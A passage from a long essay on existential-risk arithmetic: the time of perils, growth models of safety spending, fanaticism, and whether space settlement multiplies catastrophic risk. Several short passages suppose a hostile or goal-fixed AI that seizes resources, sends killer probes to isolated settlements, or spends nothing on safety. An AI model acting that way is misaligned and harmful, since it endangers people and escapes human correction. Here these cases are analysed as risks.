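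Ord replied in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Three mistakes*. He argued that an intervention today does not have to reduce later risk itself, as long as there is some chance that the risk will fall anyway. He thought a one-in-a-million chance would be enough for Bostrom's purposes, and his own estimate was much higher. This answers the objection that Bostrom's calculation is impossible, but the calculation then requires a larger cut in this century's risk. If lasting safety has a one-in-a-million chance, this century's risk must fall by a whole percentage point to raise the chance of surviving the billion years by 10^−8. A cut of 10^−8 in this century's risk would then be worth a hundred lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

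Thorstad's second complaint is that estimates for a single hazard often leave out all the others. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what the world would gain by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. Thorstad added the other hazards to their calculation. With a biological risk of 0.5 percent per century and a total risk of 20 percent, saving a year of life costs $200 if the cut is permanent and $1,000 if it lasts one century. If the total risk is 1 percent, the costs are 50 cents and $50. Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per year of life, roughly what the best global health charities achieve. A permanent cut is therefore five times as cost-effective as a one-century cut when the total risk is 20 percent, and a hundred times as cost-effective when it is 1 percent.

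The third objection is that lasting safety may benefit far fewer people than Bostrom assumes. His calculation keeps the population at a billion for a billion years. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even with no catastrophe. On that projection, raising the birth rate could matter as much as preventing extinction.

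Thorstad also discusses cooperation between generations. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million. Each generation suffers only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and it cannot monitor or punish its successors. Thorstad asks how a generation could ethically bind its successors, who have no voice in the agreement. Ord praised this part of the paper and mentioned, as one strategy, a constitution for humanity that commits each generation to a shrinking share of a finite risk budget. This comes closer to entrenchment than the norms and institutions in the rest of Ord's programme, although a constitution can allow for its own amendment.

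### When the effects fade

Thorstad mostly compares cuts in risk that last a century with cuts that last for ever. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Arvo Muñoz Morán's report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also considers durations in between. It creates 20 scenarios by combining four paths for the risk (constant, one time of perils, two separate perils, and steady decline) with five paths for the value of a year. In each scenario, an action cuts the annual risk by 0.01% of its existing level for between one and 2,000 years.

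With one time of perils and no growth in value, an action that lasts one year is worth 0.0018 years of the present world's value. An action that lasts 50 years is worth 50 times as much. A 2,000-year action lasts 40 times as long as the 50-year one but is worth only about 3.5 times as much. Muñoz Morán concludes that an extra year of persistence adds the most value when an action would otherwise end soon, because humanity may not be around to benefit from the later years. With two perils, the 2,000-year action is worth more than twice as much as a 500-year one because it is still working when the second peril arrives.

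The returns diminish partly because the cut is small. It leaves the risk almost unchanged, so extending the guarantee soon stops adding value, much as in the 2 percent column above. If a safeguard brought the total risk close to zero, extending it would keep adding value for far longer.

The choice of scenario matters even more than persistence. For an action that lasts five years, the values run from 0.0005 years, or about four hours of the present world, to some 55,000 years. The largest values come from scenarios that combine a time of perils with cubic growth. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions will lower the risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else may well have done something similar later. He does not test this hypothesis. If he is right, few real safeguards will last as long as those in the bottom rows of these tables.

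Expected value calculations also break down for the lasting safety that Ord wants humanity to reach. Muñoz Morán proves that the expected value of the future is finite in all the growth scenarios if the risk settles at some level above zero, but the proof does not cover a risk that keeps falling towards zero. In Ord's example of a risk that falls by a tenth each century, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever, so the expected number of centuries is infinite. Thorstad accepts that ending all risk for good would have infinite value, but says he knows of no proposal that could do it. Comparing two safeguards that each offer some chance of surviving for ever requires a cut-off, such as a billion years.

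In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney considers events that could cancel a long-run effect. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their choices affect the far future. In his example, a philanthropist has $1 million to spend. Spending it on public health programmes would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion, a deliberately pessimistic guess. That gain lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which the philanthropist's choice makes no difference. For example, a later war might kill everyone anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved to take its place.

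Such events arrive at a constant rate, so the chance that the effect survives shrinks exponentially. If humanity stays on Earth, preventing extinction beats public health only if the rate is below about 1.2 in a hundred million per year. If humanity settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold is about 1.35 in ten thousand per year, or 1.3 percent per century. These thresholds are sensitive to the other guesses. If the money buys 5,000 times as much safety and the solar system supports 100 times as much value as today, the threshold is 0.6 percent per year even if humanity never leaves the solar system. That is a much higher risk than Ord's estimate of one in six per century.

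Tarsney's model raises a problem for permanent safeguards. In the model, an effect lasts only if the good state persists once people achieve it and the bad state would have persisted if they had not. Preventing extinction meets the second condition well, because an extinct species does not come back. Institutional reform does poorly on both conditions, since later people can undo a reform, or make it themselves if this generation fails to. Tarsney therefore suspects that events that nullify the effect are more common for reforms than for direct work on extinction risk. Entrenching a reform might stop later people from undoing it, but does not address the possibility that they would have made it anyway.

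### What a small chance of lasting safety is worth

Few people are certain that a risk of 20 percent per century will continue for ever, and a little doubt greatly changes the value of reducing it. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in a constant 20 percent risk and assigns a 1 percent chance to two centuries at that level followed by a risk of 0.01 percent per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is then worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160, or about 1.7 centuries, and 94 percent of that value comes from the unlikely scenario. If the later risk in that scenario is instead one in 95 million, the cut is worth about 15,000 centuries.

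The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes this reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state of almost no risk is possible, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there. Thorstad's objections then divide the value of preventing extinction by about 100, which hardly matters when some estimates of the possible future population run to 10^52. Thorstad's conclusion needs the probability of a long future to fall as fast as its value rises, and on this view even slight doubt about such a model leaves the expected value of preventing extinction enormous.

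Ord also doubts the constant-risk model, and regards a risk that stays high as the more contentious assumption. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low extinction rates do occur in nature. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had assumed that humanity could last a million years. Ord pointed out that even a one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would make their assumption too low; 500 million years divided by 400 is 1.25 million. The nautilus's record shows that natural risk can be low, which few people dispute, but it is little evidence about the human-made dangers that account for most of Ord's one-in-six estimate.

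Tarsney reaches a similar result with his own model. He assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to large-scale space settlement and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the nullifying rate is at most one in a million per year. Preventing extinction then beats public health by a factor of about 47, even with his pessimistic guess about what the money can do. But he notes that, on some reasonable assumptions, the advantage could depend on a chain of events with a joint probability of 10^−18 or less. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* to let tiny probabilities of vast payoffs decide what to do, and they have not agreed on how to avoid it. Ord suggested that Thorstad would have a better case if he accepted the expected values and questioned whether people should act on them.

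A reader's comment on *Contra Thorstad* raises a different problem. The original case for reducing existential risk assumed only dangerous technology and a large future. The revised case also assumes some technology powerful enough to remove almost all other dangers, and people who do not expect superintelligent AI have little reason to believe in one. The reply is therefore more convincing to someone who already has a mechanism for lasting safety in mind. Without one, a 1 or 10 percent chance of lasting safety is a number chosen because zero seems too confident, rather than an estimate that others can argue with, and it then accounts for nearly all the value in the calculation. Another commenter asked Ord why he found it more contentious to assume that the risk will stay high than that it will fall, and called this "really the heart of the disagreement".

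## Would the risk fall without permanent safeguards?

Anyone who expects the risk to fall needs to explain why. The usual explanations are that people will get richer and buy more safety, grow wiser, or run out of dangerous things to invent. If any of these is right, permanent safeguards may not be the only way to survive, which would weaken the fourth step of the argument.

### Getting richer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, modelled an economy that produces two things, consumption and safety. Safety covers everything from arms treaties to laboratory containment. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

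k × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output, k is a constant, and ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner illustrates the model with ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. Doubling consumption then raises the risk by 32 percent, and safety output has to grow two and a half times to cancel the increase. If both double, the risk rises by 7 percent. An economy that always spends the same share on safety therefore becomes more dangerous as it grows, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

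If β were larger than ε, growth would make the world safer even if the share of effort spent on safety stayed the same. Aschenbrenner thinks this unlikely because the economy and the danger both grew enormously over the past century, even though that share seems to have risen from almost nothing.

People in the model can still survive because, as they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Workers, and later scientists, therefore move into safety work. This happens even though Aschenbrenner assumes that people are impatient and have no special concern for distant generations.

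The result has two main requirements. The value of extra consumption must fall by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption. Economists write this rate as γ, and most studies of asset prices and labour supply put it above 1. Research must also be productive enough to keep up with the growing danger, which in the model means that (ε − β)/β must be smaller than a measure of research productivity that economists place between 0.5 and 2. Aschenbrenner's numbers give one third, which meets this condition. But if ε were 0.75, β slightly below 0.5 and research productivity only 0.5, the condition would fail and catastrophe would come whatever society did. He calls this case "surprisingly possible".

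When both requirements hold, the risk follows an inverted U, starting low, rising as the economy grows, then falling as people shift resources to safety. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, the present risk is 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent a century, and it is still rising because about 95 percent of workers produce consumption goods. Economists call a similar pattern in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve. On this account, the time of perils is the stage when people can afford dangerous technology but are not yet rich enough to pay for much safety.

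### Passing through quickly

A later paper with the same title (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) begins with a simpler model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The danger of each level is roughly its yearly risk multiplied by the years people spend there. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent if people spend a century at that level and 4.9 percent if they spend 50 years. Faster development therefore lowers the cumulative risk if later levels are safe. If later levels never become safe, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed. A society that stopped developing would face its current risk forever, and one that a disaster returned to 1924 technology would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

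In this model, the height of the peak in risk doesn't affect the case for speeding through, because people have to cross the peak anyway and do better to cross it fast. A reader of the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that speeding through might fail if the peak is high enough. That objection holds if speed itself adds danger, for example because hurried experiments go wrong more often.

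Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this model gives no reason to think later levels will be safe. With only this model to go on, people would be speeding up "on the blind hope that the associated risk trend eventually reverses".

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2025) second model, better technology always makes the world more dangerous, but people can use policy to lower the risk by consuming only part of what their technology allows. They might ban a risky process or pay for pandemic detection. With γ at 1.5 and technology growing at 2 percent a year, the risk peaks about 25 years from now and then falls permanently, and the chance of never suffering a human-made catastrophe is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises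 risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

In the 2024 simulation, whose numbers are only illustrative, the risk eventually falls after its peak by about 0.4 percent a year, or a third each century. This is much faster than the tenth per century in Ord's example. To reduce the risk this quickly, people give up a growing share of what they could consume. Five centuries after the peak, they consume less than 0.3 percent of what they could, though they are still about 50 times richer than they were at the peak. About nine tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

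Every tenfold cut in the risk requires a 100,000-fold rise in potential output. Reaching one in 95 million per century, the level that gives a 90 percent chance of lasting a billion years, would take about 4,000 years of steady growth and an economy some 10^35 times larger, which nobody should expect. With these numbers, catastrophe becomes certain again unless technology keeps growing faster than the fifth power of time.

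### Who would buy the safety?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's model one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that consumption drives the risk. Most people who think the risk is high worry about AI and engineered pandemics, which come from advances in technology. The 2024 model partly addresses this objection, because in it technology raises the risk directly. But it still lets society as a whole lower the risk by consuming less. That fits carbon emissions well, but it fits a group building a virus in secret only if the money everyone else saves pays for catching the group or stopping the virus.

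Thorstad also argues that safety work can be dangerous. Extra labour can't stop a large asteroid without new deflection technology, which people could misuse. This problem is serious for some kinds of safety work but minor for others, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which gives an attacker little help.

His most damaging objection is that we cannot assume societies will spend the right amount on safety. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it. Electoral cycles and ordinary biases also discourage spending. Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, similarly objects that Aschenbrenner treats policy as a single decision by a world maximising its own welfare. Competition makes this assumption even less realistic. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find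 that the danger from a race to build human-level AI depends on market structure, resources and the institutions that set the balance between speed and safety.

Current spending supports Thorstad's view. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates safety effort because it leaves out the consumption that people forgo under regulation. Even so, the gap between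 current spending and the level Jones's models justify is very large.

Some evidence suggests a shift towards safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that in rich countries health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, and that the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But a country keeps most of the benefit of spending on its own hospitals and clean air, so these trends are weak evidence about whether countries will pay to protect everyone.

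Clancy also reports forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which about 170 people debated long-run dangers. The median specialist put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within some five-year period at 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. These answers imply a yearly risk of about 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05 percent afterwards, so the specialists seem to expect the danger to fall after 2050. The superforecasters' answers imply almost no change, from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. Neither group was forecasting extinction, and the yearly risk would have to fall far below 0.05 percent for humanity to be likely to avoid such a catastrophe over a long future.

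Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results depend on good policy. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable however fast technology moves, and speeding up technology reduces the chance of survival to zero. They argue that richer people will want more safety even if they care little about the distant future, so only a severe and lasting policy failure would make slower growth safer. The obstacles Thorstad lists are reasons to expect such a failure.

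### When danger makes people impatient

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that knowing about the risk of extinction can weaken people's will to prevent it. People value the future less if they may not live to see it. Having children partly offsets this effect, because parents care about the future their children will enjoy even after they themselves die, but extinction would leave no descendants to enjoy it. If family size is constant and there are no other causes of impatience, the rate at which people discount the future equals the risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 0.1 percent a year values a benefit a century away at about 90 percent of its full value, while someone who puts it at 1 percent a year values it at about 37 percent.

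The paradox affects some kinds of safety work more than others. If people also discount the future at an ordinary 2 percent a year, a rise in the yearly risk from 0.1 to 1 percent makes the future worth about 30 percent less to them. But there is then ten times as much risk to remove, so halving this year's risk is worth about seven times as much. Safeguards whose benefits come centuries later become less valuable. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people would still pay for a measure if they were convinced it would lower the risk, and they recommend binding institutions, such as enforced weapons treaties, to make up for the impatience.

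In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the same two economists apply Aschenbrenner's formula to a world run by AI. If the AI's goals can still change, they expect it to respond to the danger from growth by spending on safety, as people would. If its goals become fixed before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, it spends nothing on safety, the risk climbs with consumption, and extinction is certain in the long run. The dangers they consider include accumulating pollutants, events that could set off a nuclear war, and people's loss of purpose in an automated world. Wealth can reduce the risk only if someone can still notice new dangers and pay to reduce them.

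### Growing wiser

Sagan thought the danger came from power that had outgrown wisdom, and Ord hopes that wisdom will catch up. Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could become more prudent, patient and united even if individual people stay much the same. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why wisdom would grow so much, or how it would make the risk fall so far. He tests the idea on two of Ord's virtues.

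A country that acts only for its own citizens counts only the harm extinction would do to them. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Thorstad treats this twentyfold increase as the most that unity could bring because he says many countries have at least 5 percent of the world's population, but only India and China do. The United States has about 4 percent, and for a country with 1 percent the increase would be a hundredfold.

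The correction does not change much. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, with their illustrative numbers, a twentyfold rise in concern cuts consumption by 70 percent and lowers the risk about elevenfold, so a risk of 20 percent per century would fall to about 2 percent. A hundredfold rise would lower the risk about fortyfold, to 0.5 percent per century, but the average wait for a catastrophe would still be only 20,000 years.

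Thorstad also doubts that governments will become much more patient. Governments can appoint commissioners for future generations or convene citizens' assemblies to represent them, and he accepts that such reforms have strengthened climate policy. But he expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

Thorstad concedes that several virtues together might do what one cannot. A better reply to him is that wisdom could reduce risk by growing steadily, without any great leap. In the same model, Ord's decline in risk of a tenth per century requires concern for the future to grow by only about 14 percent a century if nothing else changes. After 10,000 years at that rate, concern would be about half a million times what it is now. Nobody has explained why it would keep growing for so long. Each generation also has to learn patience again, and some will learn less than their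 parents did.

### Running out of dangerous inventions

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which would destroy the civilisation that draws them. If the urn holds a limited number of balls, or if technology has a ceiling, the drawing will eventually stop. Jones used the same idea in a 2016 model he called "Russian roulette". In this model, all the danger would be step hazard, which stops adding up once the steps are over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that faster development would change only when the danger comes, and that the only way to avoid the later draws is to stop drawing first.

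Existing weapons and climate instability would keep adding risk even if growth and research stopped. Some critics of Aschenbrenner's model think the risk would then fall almost to zero, because they attribute most of it to new experiments. But even 1 percent per century from the existing sources would make a catastrophe very likely over a long future.

A technological ceiling would also end the protection that comes from growing wealth. Once technology stops improving in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people have no reason to keep raising the share of consumption they sacrifice for safety, and the risk stays constant. With their illustrative numbers, the risk would stay at about 2 percent per century if growth stopped 500 years from now. It is therefore a mistake to treat wealth and a ceiling as protections that reinforce each other, since wealth lowers the risk only while growth continues.

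The technological ceiling could be safe if defence turns out to be easier than attack once people have invented everything, but nobody can know this about technology that does not exist yet. Thorstad thinks the natural inference from today's dangers is the opposite, because if powerful technology makes the present risk high, more powerful technology should make it higher.

### When fewer people can do more damage

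Some writers doubt that lasting security is possible. They argue that technology keeps lowering the number of people, and the level of skill, needed to kill everyone, so each generation must become more vigilant or die. If nothing offsets this trend, the risk rises steeply. Suppose that one capable person in a million would cause a catastrophe in a given century. With a thousand capable people the risk is 0.1 percent per century, with a million it is 63 percent, and with ten million it is above 99.99 percent. The number of capable people could grow this way without any new inventions, as old ones became cheaper and easier to use.

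Biology is the main worry. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to building biological weapons was the difficulty of the research. Materials were less of a barrier than they are for nuclear weapons. Clancy expects AI to make the research much easier. Keeping the knowledge secret may not work for long. In a 1955 essay that Clancy discusses, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that secrecy rarely lasts more than about five years.

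The trend need not continue, though. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, only states have built one, because the materials are hard to make and easy to guard. Access to dangerous biological tools might stay similarly limited if people controlled the equipment and the supply of DNA. Those controls would be a deliberate safeguard, and people would have to maintain them for as long as the tools existed.

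People who give up on lasting security propose that each generation protect the next one to three generations and train its successors to do the same. They compare this to mathematical induction, where showing that a statement holds for one number shows that it holds for the next.

### What would be left for safeguards to do

If growing wealth does reduce the risk, it will do so by leading people to choose safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that one of the main benefits of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. Countries would still need treaties or common institutions to choose their level of safety jointly, and even then the chance of catastrophe in the simulation is about 35 percent. But entrenching the safeguards would add little, because each generation would want more safety than the one before. A standard fixed too early might even limit later people to less protection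 than they would choose.

If growing wiser is how humanity survives, safeguards mainly need to protect people during the centuries before they are wise enough. Permanent rules would then be hard to justify, because the people who wrote them would be less wise than the later generations who had to obey them.

If the stock of possible inventions is limited, people would have more to do. They would need strong protection at each dangerous step, and afterwards some way to contain the weapons and knowledge that remained. The remaining risk would not fall by itself, because wealth would have stopped growing and there would be nothing new to learn. Of the three scenarios, this one gives the strongest case for lasting protection, because the dangers would be known and would stay much the same, so a rule that worked once might go on working.

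If the risk does not fall for any of these reasons, only safeguards can reduce it. Starting from a risk of 20 percent per century, they would have to cut it about 19,000-fold for a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million years, and about 19 million-fold for a billion, while the number of people able to cause a disaster kept growing. Protecting one generation at a time is easier for the people involved, but the risk of a failed handover also accumulates. If each handover succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the chain has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years.

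## Does settling space end the danger or multiply it?

Settling other planets might keep humanity alive without unusual wealth, wisdom or permanent rules. If an asteroid killed everyone on one planet, people from the others could resettle it. As with Eubanks's hard drives, a slowly growing number of independent settlements would give humanity some chance of lasting forever.

In the "Security among the stars?" section of *The Precipice*, Ord accepts the statistics but doubts that the settlements would be independent. He thinks war, disease or tyranny on one planet would make the same trouble somewhat more likely on others, and he expects a few dangers to strike everywhere if they strike anywhere. One example is an AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy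 everything it reached. Extra settlements cannot reduce the risk of such common-cause failures.

### Distance as protection

Thorstad argues that settling space is unlikely to reduce the risk enough to end the time of perils. Matthew Rendall disagrees in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), arguing that only a few settlements have to survive for humanity to have a long future. He expects distance to make war between planets difficult and mostly pointless, as it once did between Europe and the Americas. Planets far from an attacker would have time to prepare, and societies with little contact would have few reasons to fight.

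A hostile AI or a computer virus could still travel between planets as a signal, but Rendall points out that a signal needs someone to receive it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and live on without it.

Readers who replied to Rendall objected to this picture. A hostile AI could send a killer probe, which needs no receiver and is much easier to launch than a colony. Distance within the solar system gives little protection, since even a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. People on other planets would also need advanced machinery to stay alive, so a settlement that lost its technology would probably die out. Rendall answers that an attacker would be at a disadvantage over such distances and would need a strange motive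 to pursue such isolated people. One reader replied that an AI that wanted every available resource would have the same reason to attack Pluto as a remote island on Earth.

Rendall's case is more convincing for settlements around other stars, but those are far in the future. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity would have an 11 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years to build them. He also acknowledges that vacuum decay might reach even the hermits.

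### When one settlement can destroy them all

Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that settling space could increase the danger, because each new settlement adds to the risk if any one of them could start a disaster that destroys them all. Besides vacuum decay, Stone lists self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations, hostile superintelligent AI, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Stone thinks the most likely motive for starting such a disaster would be a wish to end vast suffering, but considers the motive unimportant because, with enough settlements and time, somebody would start one deliberately or by accident.

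Ord had not noticed this effect before. In a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, he wrote that a galaxy of 100 billion settled star systems would undergo "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century". Each system would have to keep its contribution to one in ten trillion to hold the risk for the whole galaxy at 1 percent per century, and to about one in ten billion billion to give the galaxy a 90 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

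In Ord's worked example, each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilisation on every planet. Survivors resettle any planet that fails, so humanity ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or if one of them destroys the rest. For a small number of planets, n, the total risk per century is close to 0.1^n + n/1,000,000.

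| Settled planets | All fail separately | One destroys all | Total risk per century | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% | effectively zero |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% | 93% |
| 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | effectively zero | 63% | 63% | effectively zero |

In this example, the risk is lowest with six planets, and it is higher with a million planets than with one. Ord chose the inputs arbitrarily, but the risk falls and then rises as planets are added whenever each planet's chance of destroying everyone is small compared with its chance of a local disaster. Even with six planets, the total risk is about 660 times too high for a 90 percent chance of lasting a billion years. If each planet's chance of destroying everyone were one in a billion, nine planets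 would be safest, and their total risk of about one in 100 million would be low enough.

This arithmetic is a problem for a common standard of acceptable risk. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković defends settlement and describes the "asteroid test", which accepts a human-made risk if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one. Scientists have traditionally put the natural risk, a large asteroid impact, at about one in 100 million per year. That is one in a million per century, the same as each planet's chance of destroying everyone in Ord's example. A million planets could each just meet the standard and together create a 63 percent risk of destroying everyone every century. Ord suggests dividing the acceptable risk by the number of settlements, so the limit on each one would tighten as humanity spread.

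### Could a settlement really do this?

Physicists do not know whether vacuum decay is possible. The vacuum is *metastable* if a lower-energy state exists that it could fall into, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, report a survey of 20 physicists, whose average estimate was a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum is metastable. If it is, they gave an average 18.8 percent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could set off the decay. Eleven of the 20 put that second chance at zero, and five put it between 90 and 100 percent. (The individual answers that the paper describes imply an average of at least 25 percent, so the 18.8 percent figure seems to be a mistake.)

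Several physicists who answered zero argued that the heat of the early universe, or natural collisions since then, would already have triggered the decay. Those who gave high answers reasoned that a determined civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. Lukas Finnveden disputes this in a comment on Stone's essay. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter to build one from.

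*Destroying the universe* (2026) estimates a 25 percent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay. One way would be to start a bubble of decay in the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. This would take less than a kilojoule, roughly the energy needed to lift a 100-kilogram weight by a metre. But many Higgs particles would have to converge in step on a region far smaller than a proton, and known physics offers no practical way to arrange that. Tiny black holes might also trigger decay, if some disputed calculations are right. With existing methods, accelerating a particle to the energy needed to make one would take a machine almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way.

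Cosmic rays have collided with each other at energies far above those of any human collider, which is good evidence that the next few generations of colliders are safe. But natural collisions involve two particles at a time, or very rarely three, so we can learn almost nothing from them about an engineered collision of a great many particles.

Ćirković calls galaxy-destroying weapons "unreasonable" speculation. He calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take the entire mass-energy of more than 3,000 Suns. That is a good argument against a giant bomb, but it does not apply to vacuum decay, which would release its own energy as it spread. His claim that nobody knows whether the vacuum is metastable is stronger, and the physicists' widely varying answers support it.

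For self-replicating machines and interstellar weapons, the dispute is over whether attack or defence has the advantage. Stone thinks attack always wins in the end. Finnveden thinks defence is more likely to win, because an attacker would have to focus enormous energy on a small target from far away, and the target could dodge by moving unpredictably.

Another commenter, Michael St Jules, suspected that Stone treats the dangers at different settlements as more independent than they are, since all the settlements share the same physics. If there is a 25 percent chance that triggering vacuum decay is possible, settling 100 billion systems brings the chance of disaster by that route close to 25 percent, and it can't go higher. Stone's claim that a disaster is effectively certain therefore depends on at least one of these dangers being real. Stone's confidence that they are real and could destroy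 a galactic civilisation ranges "from 20% to 70% depending on the day". Even the lower figure is above Ord's one-in-six estimate of the total risk this century.

### What it would take to govern the settlers

Stone concludes that a galactic civilisation would need a governing system that can:

- spread ahead of the settlers, or at least with them;
- resist every attempt to overthrow, manipulate or avoid it;
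- identify every possible route to a galaxy-wide disaster or to astronomical suffering;
- observe any activity that might lead to one;
- stop anyone who tries;
- find emerging alien civilisations and bring them in or cooperate with them.

Stone says the requirements for knowledge and power "basically describe God", and thinks that meeting them would probably take a superintelligent AI. Such a system would go well beyond an unamendable treaty because the governed would have no way out, and Stone admits that it sounds authoritarian.

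In a February 2026 sequel, Stone looked for less drastic answers. Disaster becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are *powerful* enough to cause it, *divergent* enough to make their own choices, and *abundant*. Removing any one condition would greatly reduce the danger.

To reduce actors' power, people could limit each civilisation to fewer resources than it would need to trigger a disaster. An enforcer with more resources than anyone else could uphold the limit, or neighbours could join forces against any civilisation that exceeded it. But civilisations might secretly pool their resources, and the enforcer could itself cause a disaster. The limit would also do little against dangers that take few resources to create, as self-replicating machines might. Jacob Watts, another commenter, suggested a narrower safeguard, a monitoring system that checks only for dangerous projects, deletes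 everything else it sees and alerts others instead of acting itself.

People could reduce divergence by sending the same AI systems to every star and updating them from a central authority. All the settlements would then behave alike, so the chance of a disaster would be close to either zero or one, and a single shared flaw would cause failures across the whole galaxy.

Advanced civilisations might also agree, without any central control, not to run experiments that could destroy everyone. This could happen if there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful society would discover, or if similar AI systems guide them all. Stone counts this possibility among the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. The civilisations would need to agree only on avoiding such experiments, but agreement would not prevent accidents. Ord's point about 100 billion centuries of risk applies even if every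 settlement has good intentions.

Settlements could also weaken the link between them by moving so far apart that they can't affect each other. Jelle Donders suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would soon be safe from one another. Dan Keys corrected him in the discussion of Stone's essay. Two probes that each leave home at 70 percent of light speed move apart at about 94 percent of light speed relative to each other, so a signal or a disaster from one can still reach the other. The expansion of the universe would eventually cut them off, but only after about 20 billion years, according to an estimate Keys got from an AI model. A civilisation with a risk of one in 95 million per century would have a 12 percent chance of surviving that long.

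*Destroying the universe* models a race between settlers and vacuum decay. If decay starts in each galaxy a time T after people settle it, the outermost settlers escape only if they expand faster than e^(−T/H) times the speed of light, where H, the Hubble time, is about 14 billion years. For a delay of a million years, they would have to travel at more than 99.99 percent of light speed. If they went any slower, the decay would catch nearly everyone.

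People could also keep the number of powerful actors low by staying in the solar system, sending out machines that harvest energy but have no goals of their own, or living in virtual worlds from which nobody can affect the physical one. Ord proposes similar limits, including settlements whose people live well with fairly simple technology. He doubts that population alone multiplies the danger. Doubling the number of people in a well-governed star system need not double its risk, but doubling the number of independently governed systems might. None of these measures would work against aliens, whose numbers people cannot control.

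### Why the rules may have to come before the settlers

On Earth, people can add a forgotten safeguard later because everyone it needs to cover is within reach. Once settlers have left for other stars, a new rule would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way even at light speed, and the people who received it might no longer accept the authority that sent it. Ord has long thought that humanity would want to bind all its settlements to a common constitution that forbids hostile acts and the preparation of advanced weapons. The natural time to agree on one is before anyone leaves.

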